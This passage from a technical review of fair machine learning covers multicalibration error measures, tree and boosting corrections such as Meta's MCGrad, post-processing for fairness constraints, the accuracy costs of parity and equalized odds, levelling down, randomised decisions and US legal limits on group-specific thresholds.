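They also tried using the same records for both purposes. This sometimes worked on the mortgage data, but on a credit default dataset it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models, compared with reserving separate records.

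### How the measure changes the verdict

The usual way to measure calibration error is to sort people into bins by score, compare each bin's average score with its share of positive labels, and average the gaps. In small groups, these gaps are mostly noise. If 50 people with perfectly calibrated scores are spread evenly over ten bins, five to a bin, the measured error averages about 0.15.

Hansen and colleagues mainly measured error by smoothing over neighbouring scores instead of grouping scores into bins. The choice matters on small datasets. For the decision tree on MEPS, the game-based algorithm cut the worst group's error from 0.261 to 0.156 when measured with bins, but only from 0.166 to 0.155 with smoothing, which is not a significant change. On the large text and image datasets, the two measures almost always agreed.

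Smoothing does not remove the noise in small groups. A group with 0.5% of the MEPS records has about 55 people, and fewer in the test set. Some of the best models' remaining error of about 0.08 may therefore be sampling error, which no correction can remove.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that needs no bins and allows for noise. For each group g:

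1. Put the members in order of score, and calculate each person's label minus their score.
2. Find the unbroken stretch of people for whom these differences add up to the largest total, positive or negative.
3. Divide the size of that total by the number of people in the group, n_g, to get the error D_g.
4. Divide D_g by σ_g = √(Σ s(1 − s))/n_g, where s is each member's score.

σ_g is the standard error of the group's share of positive labels if the scores are right. For a large group with perfectly calibrated scores, the ratio D_g/σ_g averages about 1.6. The final measure is the largest ratio in any group, multiplied by σ for the whole population to put it back on a scale from 0 to 1.

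Suppose everyone has a score of 0.2. In a group of 25 people, 12 have a positive label, so D_g is 0.28 and σ_g is 0.08, a ratio of 3.5. In a group of 2,500, 23% have a positive label, so D_g is 0.03 and σ_g is 0.008, a ratio of 3.75. The larger group counts as slightly worse despite its smaller error. If groups have similar scores, dividing by σ_g weights each error by the square root of the group's size, a compromise between equal weights and weighting by size. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that when scores are far from calibrated, the measure can understate serious errors in small groups.

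Their example uses 134,094 Californian households and a model that predicts which own a tablet. They generated up to 1,000 groups by repeatedly splitting the households at random on characteristics such as county and number of vehicles, and measured the error before and after isotonic regression.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole population | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Worst group, adjusted for noise | 0.057 | 0.017 |
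| Worst group, not adjusted | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Isotonic regression appears to make the worst group's scores less accurate without the adjustment, but with it the error falls by more than two-thirds. Some of the remaining error is probably not due to chance. The largest ratio after correction is about 6, while even the worst of 1,000 perfectly calibrated groups would rarely exceed 4.5 under a normal approximation. Ordinary calibration therefore removed most, but not all, of the error between groups in this example.

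### Replacing score bins with trees

The original algorithm also uses bins to decide whose scores to correct. Wide bins can hide errors, and narrow bins contain few people. In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) instead learn the boundaries from the data. They train many small decision trees whose outputs add up to a correction for each person's score. Each tree sorts people by two yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person's original score is above 0.3 and whether the person is a woman.

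One tree might add 0.05 for women who score above 0.3, and another might subtract 0.05 for women who score above 0.4. Together they raise scores only for women who score between 0.3 and 0.4. In a single training run, a standard program chooses the trees that minimise the squared error.

Jin and colleagues prove that once the corrected scores are rounded to a finite set of values, their multicalibration error is at most

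√(ε_loss + ε_round),

where ε_loss is how much a second run would reduce the squared error, and ε_round is how much rounding increases it. Limited data add a further term. In the experiments, a second run improved the squared error on test data by at most 0.0001. If the other terms were zero, the bound would be 0.01. This bound weights each group's error by its size, so it says nothing about a group that makes up 1% of the population.

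The method was tested on six tasks, three of which are classification tasks. The table gives the worst group's smoothed calibration error. For methods that need bins, it uses the best of six bin counts. The multiaccuracy method corrects only each group's average score.

| | Income | Skin lesions | Toxic comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 0.282 | 0.291 | 0.119 |
| Multiaccuracy only | 0.094 | 0.169 | 0.071 |
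| Version of the original algorithm | 0.182 | 0.239 | 0.065 |
| Boosting within score bins | 0.090 | 0.144 | 0.037 |
| Trees without bins | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.025 |

The trees also made predictions more accurate on average. Squared error fell from 0.183 to 0.143 for income, from 0.226 to 0.148 for skin lesions and from 0.059 to 0.052 for comments.

These gains are much larger than those in the earlier study, partly because the starting models were worse. The income model was a linear support vector machine, a type that Hansen and colleagues had found to be poorly calibrated. The skin lesion model was trained on one collection of images, then corrected and tested on another. Jin and colleagues did not compare their method with isotonic regression, which might have produced part of the improvement. For income, multiaccuracy alone did almost as well as the trees, and the difference is well within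 the variation between runs.

### Repeated boosting at Meta

A single run can leave errors behind because changing the scores also changes who has a given score. MCGrad, which Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, therefore repeats the correction. It also frees users from listing groups, which many engineers at the company found difficult. They specify only which features to use, and the algorithm works like this:

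1. Convert the existing model's scores to log-odds.
2. Train a set of decision trees to predict the label from the features and the current score, and add their output to the log-odds.
3. Multiply the result by a constant close to 1, chosen to make the predictions fit the labels as well as possible.
4. Convert back to scores and return to step 2. Stop when another round no longer improves predictions on reserved records.
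5. Run the chosen number of rounds again on all the data.

If even the first round does not help on the reserved records, the original scores stay as they were.

Because the trees can split on the current score, they might isolate people with very low scores who all happen to have negative labels, and push their scores to zero. To prevent this, MCGrad requires the sum of s(1 − s) over the people in each final branch of a tree to be at least 20, where s is a person's score. A branch needs 80 people if they all score 0.5, but about 2,000 if they all score 0.01.

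Tax and colleagues used MCGrad to correct logistic regressions on 11 datasets, each with 11,079 to 3.2 million records. They measured the worst group's error in standard errors, as Guy and colleagues do. The table shows the average reduction in this error, first for a large set of automatically generated groups and then for fewer than 15 preselected groups per dataset.

| | Generated groups | Chosen groups |
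| --- | --- | --- |
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Trees without bins | 12% | 51% |
| Original algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

The first column favours MCGrad because the other two multicalibration methods corrected only the groups chosen in advance. The method by Jin and colleagues did almost as well as MCGrad on those groups.

MCGrad reduced the error on generated groups by 93% for the largest dataset, but by only 4% for the credit default data and 3% for MEPS. The two small reductions fit the earlier finding that well-calibrated models trained on modestly sized tables have little error to correct.

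MCGrad also increased the area under the precision–recall curve, a standard measure of how well scores pick out positive cases, by 8% on average. Isotonic regression lowered it by 1% and the original algorithm by 5%. But MCGrad can add dozens of rounds of trees to a logistic regression, so part of the gain may come from using a more flexible model.

The deployment figures partly address this concern. On one Meta platform, Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 27 models that were already boosted trees with ordinary calibration. The MCGrad versions of 24 models performed significantly better, and Meta adopted them. On a second platform, they compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. Overall calibration improved for 86% of them, and the median error fell by 54%. But the error rose by at least 8% for a tenth of the models, and by at least 26% for a tenth of the 65 models in a later test. When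 they looked into some of the failures, they mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data.

These deployment tests measured calibration and predictive performance for the whole population, not for separate groups. They show that the method is practical and often improves models, but they are not evidence that it made Meta's models fairer.

MCGrad's speed helps explain its adoption. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds to correct a person's score, compared with about 1,300 for the trees without bins and 5,000 for the original algorithm.

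### What repeated boosting can guarantee

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* analyses a version of this procedure that minimises squared error. The paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence about real datasets. Its guarantees depend on which corrections the trees can make. If they can only shift a whole group's scores, the result is multiaccurate. Multicalibration requires corrections that can apply to part of a group's score range, such as one for women with scores between 0.3 and 0.4.

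Suppose the algorithm stops when a round lowers the squared error by less than α, and the lender then rounds the final scores into K bins. If each correction can change one bin, the multicalibration error is at most

K√α + 1/K.

If a correction can raise scores in some bins while lowering them in others, the bound improves to √α + 1/K. To guarantee an error of 0.1 with 20 bins, α must be 0.00000625 under the earlier bound and 0.0025 under the improved one. The squared error starts at no more than 1, so the algorithm could need up to 160,000 rounds with the smaller α, but at most 400 with the larger.

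The final rounding is necessary because almost every individual score can be wrong even when the errors cancel within each bin. This happens if the scores follow a smooth curve while the true repayment rate alternates between slightly above and slightly below it, too rapidly for the model to follow. Even with only one rounding, trees that can make finer corrections need more examples to train.

### From corrected scores to fair decisions

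The method in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, which imposes fairness constraints only after training, works because multicalibrated scores let a lender calculate each group's approval and error rates correctly. If f is the probability that the lender approves someone and s is their score, a group's true positive rate is

E[f × Y | g]/E[Y | g] = E[f × s | g]/E[s | g],

provided the scores are right on average among members of the group whom the rule treats alike. The right-hand side contains no labels, so the lender can calculate it for new applicants whose outcomes are still unknown.

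In the earlier example, the lender's scores of 0.2 and 0.8 were too extreme for women and not extreme enough for men. If the lender approves everyone with the higher score, the scores imply a true positive rate of 80% for both sexes. The real rates are 70% for women and 90% for men, so a method that relied on the original scores would not detect the gap.

After correction, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7 for women and 0.1 and 0.9 for men, and the gap is visible. A linear programme can then find the most accurate way to remove it. In this example, the solution is to refuse a random two in nine of the men who score 0.9, which raises the overall error from 20% to 24.4%.

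If the lender's thresholds depend on both sex and age, women's true positive rate depends on how many older and younger women would repay at each score. The lender therefore has to correct scores for every combination of groups that its decision rule treats differently, not just for the groups it wants to compare. This brings back the problem of small cells.

Score correction saves the most computation over retraining when a lender wants to compare several fairness rules. Suppose the lender wants to try three criteria at ten tolerances each. If the reductions method needs 50 rounds for each of the 30 combinations, the lender has to train 1,500 models. With score correction, it trains and corrects one model, then solves 30 linear programmes, which might take seconds each. The lender can keep using the same scores if a regulator later changes the criterion, as long as the scores are calibrated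 for the groups the new rule uses and the population has not changed.

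## How much accuracy is lost and who bears the cost

A fair classifier can make more mistakes than an unconstrained one for three reasons. If groups have different base rates, demographic parity forces wrong decisions even on a lender that knows in advance who will repay. If the lender's probabilities are wrong, it changes the decisions of the wrong people. And if it fits many adjustments to a small sample, some of them respond to chance. The total is

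error = lowest possible error + cost of parity + cost of wrong probabilities + cost of noise,

where the first two terms describe a lender that knows the true probabilities. Better models and more data shrink the last two terms but not the cost of parity. The bounds that Xian and Zhao give for LinearPost cover only those last two terms. None of the terms shows who receives the extra wrong decisions.

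### The price of unequal base rates

In the first lending example, 60 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men would repay. If the lender could tell exactly who would repay and approved only them, it would make no mistakes, but the approval rates would be 20 percentage points apart. To close the gap, the lender has to approve women who will default, refuse men who would repay, or do some of each. Any of these choices makes 20 of the 200 decisions wrong, an error rate of 10%.

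When groups differ in size, the loss of accuracy depends on whose decisions are changed. If women were a fifth of applicants, closing the gap by changing women's decisions would add errors for 4% of all applicants, while changing men's would add errors for 16%. The most accurate solution therefore makes all the extra errors in the minority group. If that group has the higher base rate, these errors are refusals of qualified people, much like the missed cases that Ionescu and colleagues found after reweighting.

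Parity can reduce accuracy less when outcomes are uncertain, as they are in practice. For example, refusing someone with a 55% chance of repaying adds only 0.1 mistakes on average compared with approving them. Equalized odds doesn't reduce accuracy when outcomes are perfectly predictable, because a perfect classifier satisfies it, but it reduces accuracy substantially when the lender predicts one group better than another.

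### Eight cells, two standards of equality

The earlier example with three binary attributes and eight equal cells shows how the choice of groups changes how much accuracy is lost. Half the people have a positive label, and each attribute multiplies that share by 1.2 for people who have it and by 0.8 for people who don't. In a cell where people have exactly one attribute, the share is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.8² = 38.4%.

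The table compares three ways of selecting people when the labels are known exactly. The first two equalise the rates across all eight cells, and the third equalises them only for each attribute separately.

| | Positive labels | All cells at 38.4% | All cells at 57.6% | Single attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three attributes (1 cell) | 86.4% | 38.4% | 57.6% | 46.4% |
| Two attributes (3 cells) | 57.6% | 38.4% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
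| One attribute (3 cells) | 38.4% | 38.4% | 57.6% | 38.4% |
| No attributes (1 cell) | 25.6% | 38.4% | 57.6% | 65.6% |
| Wrongly refused, share of everyone | | 13.2% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| Wrongly selected, share of everyone | | 1.6% | 11.2% | 5.0% |
| Total error | | 14.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |

Each cell's error is the difference between its selection rate and its share of positive labels. Selecting every cell at the same rate of 38.4% gives an overall error of (48.0 + 3 × 19.2 + 12.8)/8 = 14.8%. Parity on single attributes changes only two cells, by 40 points each, so the overall error is 80/8 = 10%.

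Any common selection rate between 38.4% and 57.6% gives the same total error, but the choice of rate changes who is misclassified. At the lower rate, the classifier rejects 56% of the qualified people in the top cell. At the higher rate, it rejects only a third of them, and most of its errors come from selecting people with negative labels.

Single-attribute parity allows an even wider range of optimal solutions. The top cell's rate can be anywhere from 6.4% to 80.8% without changing total error, as long as the bottom cell's rate is 19.2 points higher. So every optimal solution favours the bottom cell, which has the fewest positive labels, over the top cell, which has the most, and some nearly exclude the top cell.

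The tolerance affects accuracy about as much as the choice of groups does. If the rates of any two cells may differ by up to 10 points, the lowest error under the stricter standard falls from 14.8% to 9.8%, slightly below the lowest error under exact parity on single attributes.

### When the model has thrown away what the correction needs

Post-processing can use only the information that the model's output contains. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases in which this limit causes a severe loss of accuracy under equalized odds.

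Suppose half of all loan applicants repay, and women make up 95% of repayers while men make up 95% of defaulters. A good credit record is slightly less informative than sex, since 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters have one, regardless of sex. A model that outputs only the more likely outcome approves every woman and refuses every man, with an error of 5%. Because its decisions depend only on sex, post-processing can equalise error rates only by giving everyone the same chance of approval, which is wrong half the time. A model that approved applicants with a good record and refused the rest would have had equal error rates from the start, with an error of 10%.

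The failure disappears if the model outputs accurate probabilities. Women then score 99% with a good record and 68% with a poor one, while men score 32% with a good record and 1% with a poor one. Thresholds of 80% for women and 20% for men approve exactly the people with good records.

Probabilities do not help if the model is too restricted to use both features. Woodworth and colleagues show that a linear model limited to one feature uses sex as that feature. After correction, its squared error is 0.25, the same as always making one constant prediction, while the best fair model of that type has an error of at most 0.09. They recommend training with an approximate fairness constraint and then correcting the result on fresh data, but they also prove that finding the best fair classifier during training is computationally hard in general.

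### Eleven thousand models

These examples do not show whether real models lose so much information. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this with 11,000 models on five large census tasks and the MEPS medical survey. For each of 11 scenarios, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms. The algorithms included four standard model types, two methods that alter the data before training, two versions of the reduction, and a fairness-constrained form of gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees.

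Earlier comparisons were often unfair to post-processing. They required it to equalise error rates exactly while other methods only came close, and they used underlying models of different quality for different methods. Cruz and Hardt addressed the second problem by "unprocessing" every model, which means choosing new thresholds for each group to maximise accuracy without any fairness constraint. This shows how good a model's scores are once the constraint is removed. They then took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and post-processed it with a linear programme at each fairness tolerance, in steps of 0.01.

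That single model matched or beat all 1,000 in every scenario, within 95% confidence intervals. The reduction took 10 to 100 times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, while solving the linear programme usually took a few seconds. But on three of the five census tasks with four racial groups, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with one of the fairness methods, so training for fairness can still be a useful way to get better scores.

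Cruz and Hardt think the counterexamples did not appear because gradient boosting on tabular data gets close to the true probabilities. They did not test images or text. The results for MEPS, their smallest dataset, were much noisier. Race was the only protected attribute, with at most four groups, so the study provides little evidence about cells with few people.

The comparisons by Yang, Huang and Chang and by Xian and Zhao were more favourable to training-time methods. In Xian and Zhao's comparison, part of the advantage may come from the amount of training data. On Adult and COMPAS, they trained the models to be post-processed on 35% of the records and reserved another 35% for the correction, but used all 70% to train the training-time methods.

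### Losses that come from fitting

The effect of post-processing can depend heavily on which data are used to fit the thresholds. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied the threshold method from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, to eight prediction tasks with one protected attribute each. With a random forest on 395 student records, the demographic parity gap between the sexes grew from 0.235 to 0.363. The forest had memorised its training records, and Narla had fitted the thresholds to those same records. When Narla fitted the thresholds to records left out of the forest's training, the gap fell to 0.007.

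Some apparent failures came from how the gap was measured. For a logistic regression on COMPAS, the correction narrowed the largest gap between racial groups of at least 30 people from 0.385 to 0.187. With smaller groups included, it seemed to widen the gap from 0.545 to 0.714, but the test set had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American.

Reported accuracy losses can also be partly unrelated to fairness. In Narla's tests on law student data, the correction cut the racial gap by 96–97% for all three models, but accuracy fell by 1 percentage point for one and by 15 to 16 points for the others. The corrected models maximised balanced accuracy, which weights the two labels equally, while the originals used a standard threshold. Without an unconstrained model that also maximised balanced accuracy, nobody can tell how much of the loss the constraint caused.

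### Several attributes at once

Accuracy may understate how much performance is lost when a fairness method handles a second attribute. Chen and colleagues found that fairness methods lost about as much accuracy with two attributes as with one, but the effect on the F1 score was about twice as large. F1 combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't count the many easy negatives that a model classifies correctly.

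In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) compared methods on the four groups formed by combining race and gender. They predicted strokes within two years among 11,160 patients with an irregular heartbeat, using seven types of model and twelve fairness methods, alone and in combination. Only about a quarter of the runs narrowed the gaps between groups, and on average the gaps grew.

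| | One method | Combined methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that narrowed the equalized odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Runs that narrowed the demographic parity gap | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Average change in equalized odds gap | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Average change in demographic parity gap | +0.061 | +0.159 |
| Average change in accuracy | −0.015 | −0.026 |

Souligne and colleagues developed the models on patients from six states and tested them on later patients from five others, where strokes were twice as common. Only 809 of the development patients were Black. If they had strokes at the average rate, Black women and Black men together accounted for fewer than 60 cases. The poor results may therefore reflect the change of population and the small subgroups as much as the methods. The best combination, reweighting followed by a group-balanced ensemble of random forests, cut the equalized odds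 gap from 0.063 to 0.014 and slightly raised accuracy, but some of this improvement may come from picking the best of many results.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses synthetic data made with differential privacy to compare fairness methods applied before, during and after training. Post-processing gave better trade-offs than the earlier interventions, which were less robust to the distortions that privacy protection adds.

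### Levelling down

The earlier equalized odds example involves levelling down. The lender randomly refuses one in nine of the men it would otherwise approve. If half of all male applicants would repay, this raises the error rate for men from 10.6% to 15%. No woman gets a better decision as a result.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that many fairness measures lead to such levelling down, including cases in which every group ends up worse off. They trace the problem to measures that record only how performance differs between groups, because a method can improve its score on these without improving anyone's treatment. They call this approach "strict egalitarianism by default" and argue that researchers do not do the measurement and reporting needed to justify it. They propose judging methods by the harms people suffer.

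In Narla's results for the Lending Club, an online lender, the original gradient boosting model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers, and did so 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter as for the richest. After correction, the ratio was almost exactly 1, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted, so at least half of the people it flagged would have repaid. Some of the increase in predicted defaults probably comes from the switch to balanced accuracy.

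One reply is that equalized odds moves the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker, as Woodworth and colleagues note, following Hardt and colleagues. A lender that predicts women's repayment badly loses money on men too, which gives it a reason to collect better data about women. This reply is convincing only where better data exist and the lender can afford them. Until the lender has such data, part of the burden still falls on qualified men, some of whom are refused loans they would otherwise get.

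Another reply is that lower accuracy does not always harm the people being classified. Under demographic parity, an extra approval counts as a mistake if the label is negative, but the applicant still gets the job or the loan. If the label reflects a past employer's prejudice, the approval may not be a mistake. This defence works for selection based on a doubtful label, but it does not justify randomly refusing people whom a reliable label shows to be qualified.

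Most of the accuracy loss may be avoidable. Cruz and Hardt explain that requiring exact equalized odds may keep all but one group below its best accuracy. In their example, allowing error rates to differ by up to 0.05 between groups let every group operate on its own ROC curve, so no decisions had to be randomized.

### Different answers for identical people

In the example with two kinds of credit record, the lender approves 40% of the women with poor records at random. The lender can't tell these women apart, so giving each the same chance arguably treats them alike. Randomly refusing men under equalized odds is harder to defend, because it can turn away an applicant who is almost certain to repay while approving a weaker one.

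A lender that decides by lottery cannot point to anything in a rejected applicant's record that separates them from someone it approved. Applicants can also raise their chance of approval by reapplying, unless the lender keeps the first result. A woman with a 40% chance on each application who applies three times has a 78% chance of at least one approval.

Randomness also makes audits harder to reproduce. Narla got different results from identical runs until he fixed the random seed for Fairlearn's prediction step, which is separate from the training seed. Fixing this seed makes a run repeatable, but two people with identical records can still get different predictions within that run.

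When groups are small, exact equality is especially hard to achieve without randomizing decisions. Woodworth and colleagues give an example in which one group has two members and the other has three, all with the same label. A deterministic classifier can select from both groups at equal rates only by selecting all five people or none.

### Legal limits on separate thresholds

A group-specific threshold explicitly uses a protected attribute to decide individual cases, which can be unlawful even if the aim is to reduce a disparity. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Yang, Huang and Chang warn more generally that changing a model's outputs may raise legal concerns.

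Lenders also cannot safely rely on equal results as a defence. Narla points out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs discrimination in US lending, does not adopt the four-fifths rule. A lender therefore cannot show that it complies just by keeping its approval ratio above 80%.

These limits affect which method is the most accurate available. The best trade-offs Cruz and Hardt found all require knowing each person's race at the time of the decision. A lender that may not use race at that point needs an attribute-blind rule or a method such as the reduction, which can use race only in training. Both still adjust decisions in response to group membership, so removing race from the final formula does not by itself settle whether the rule is lawful.
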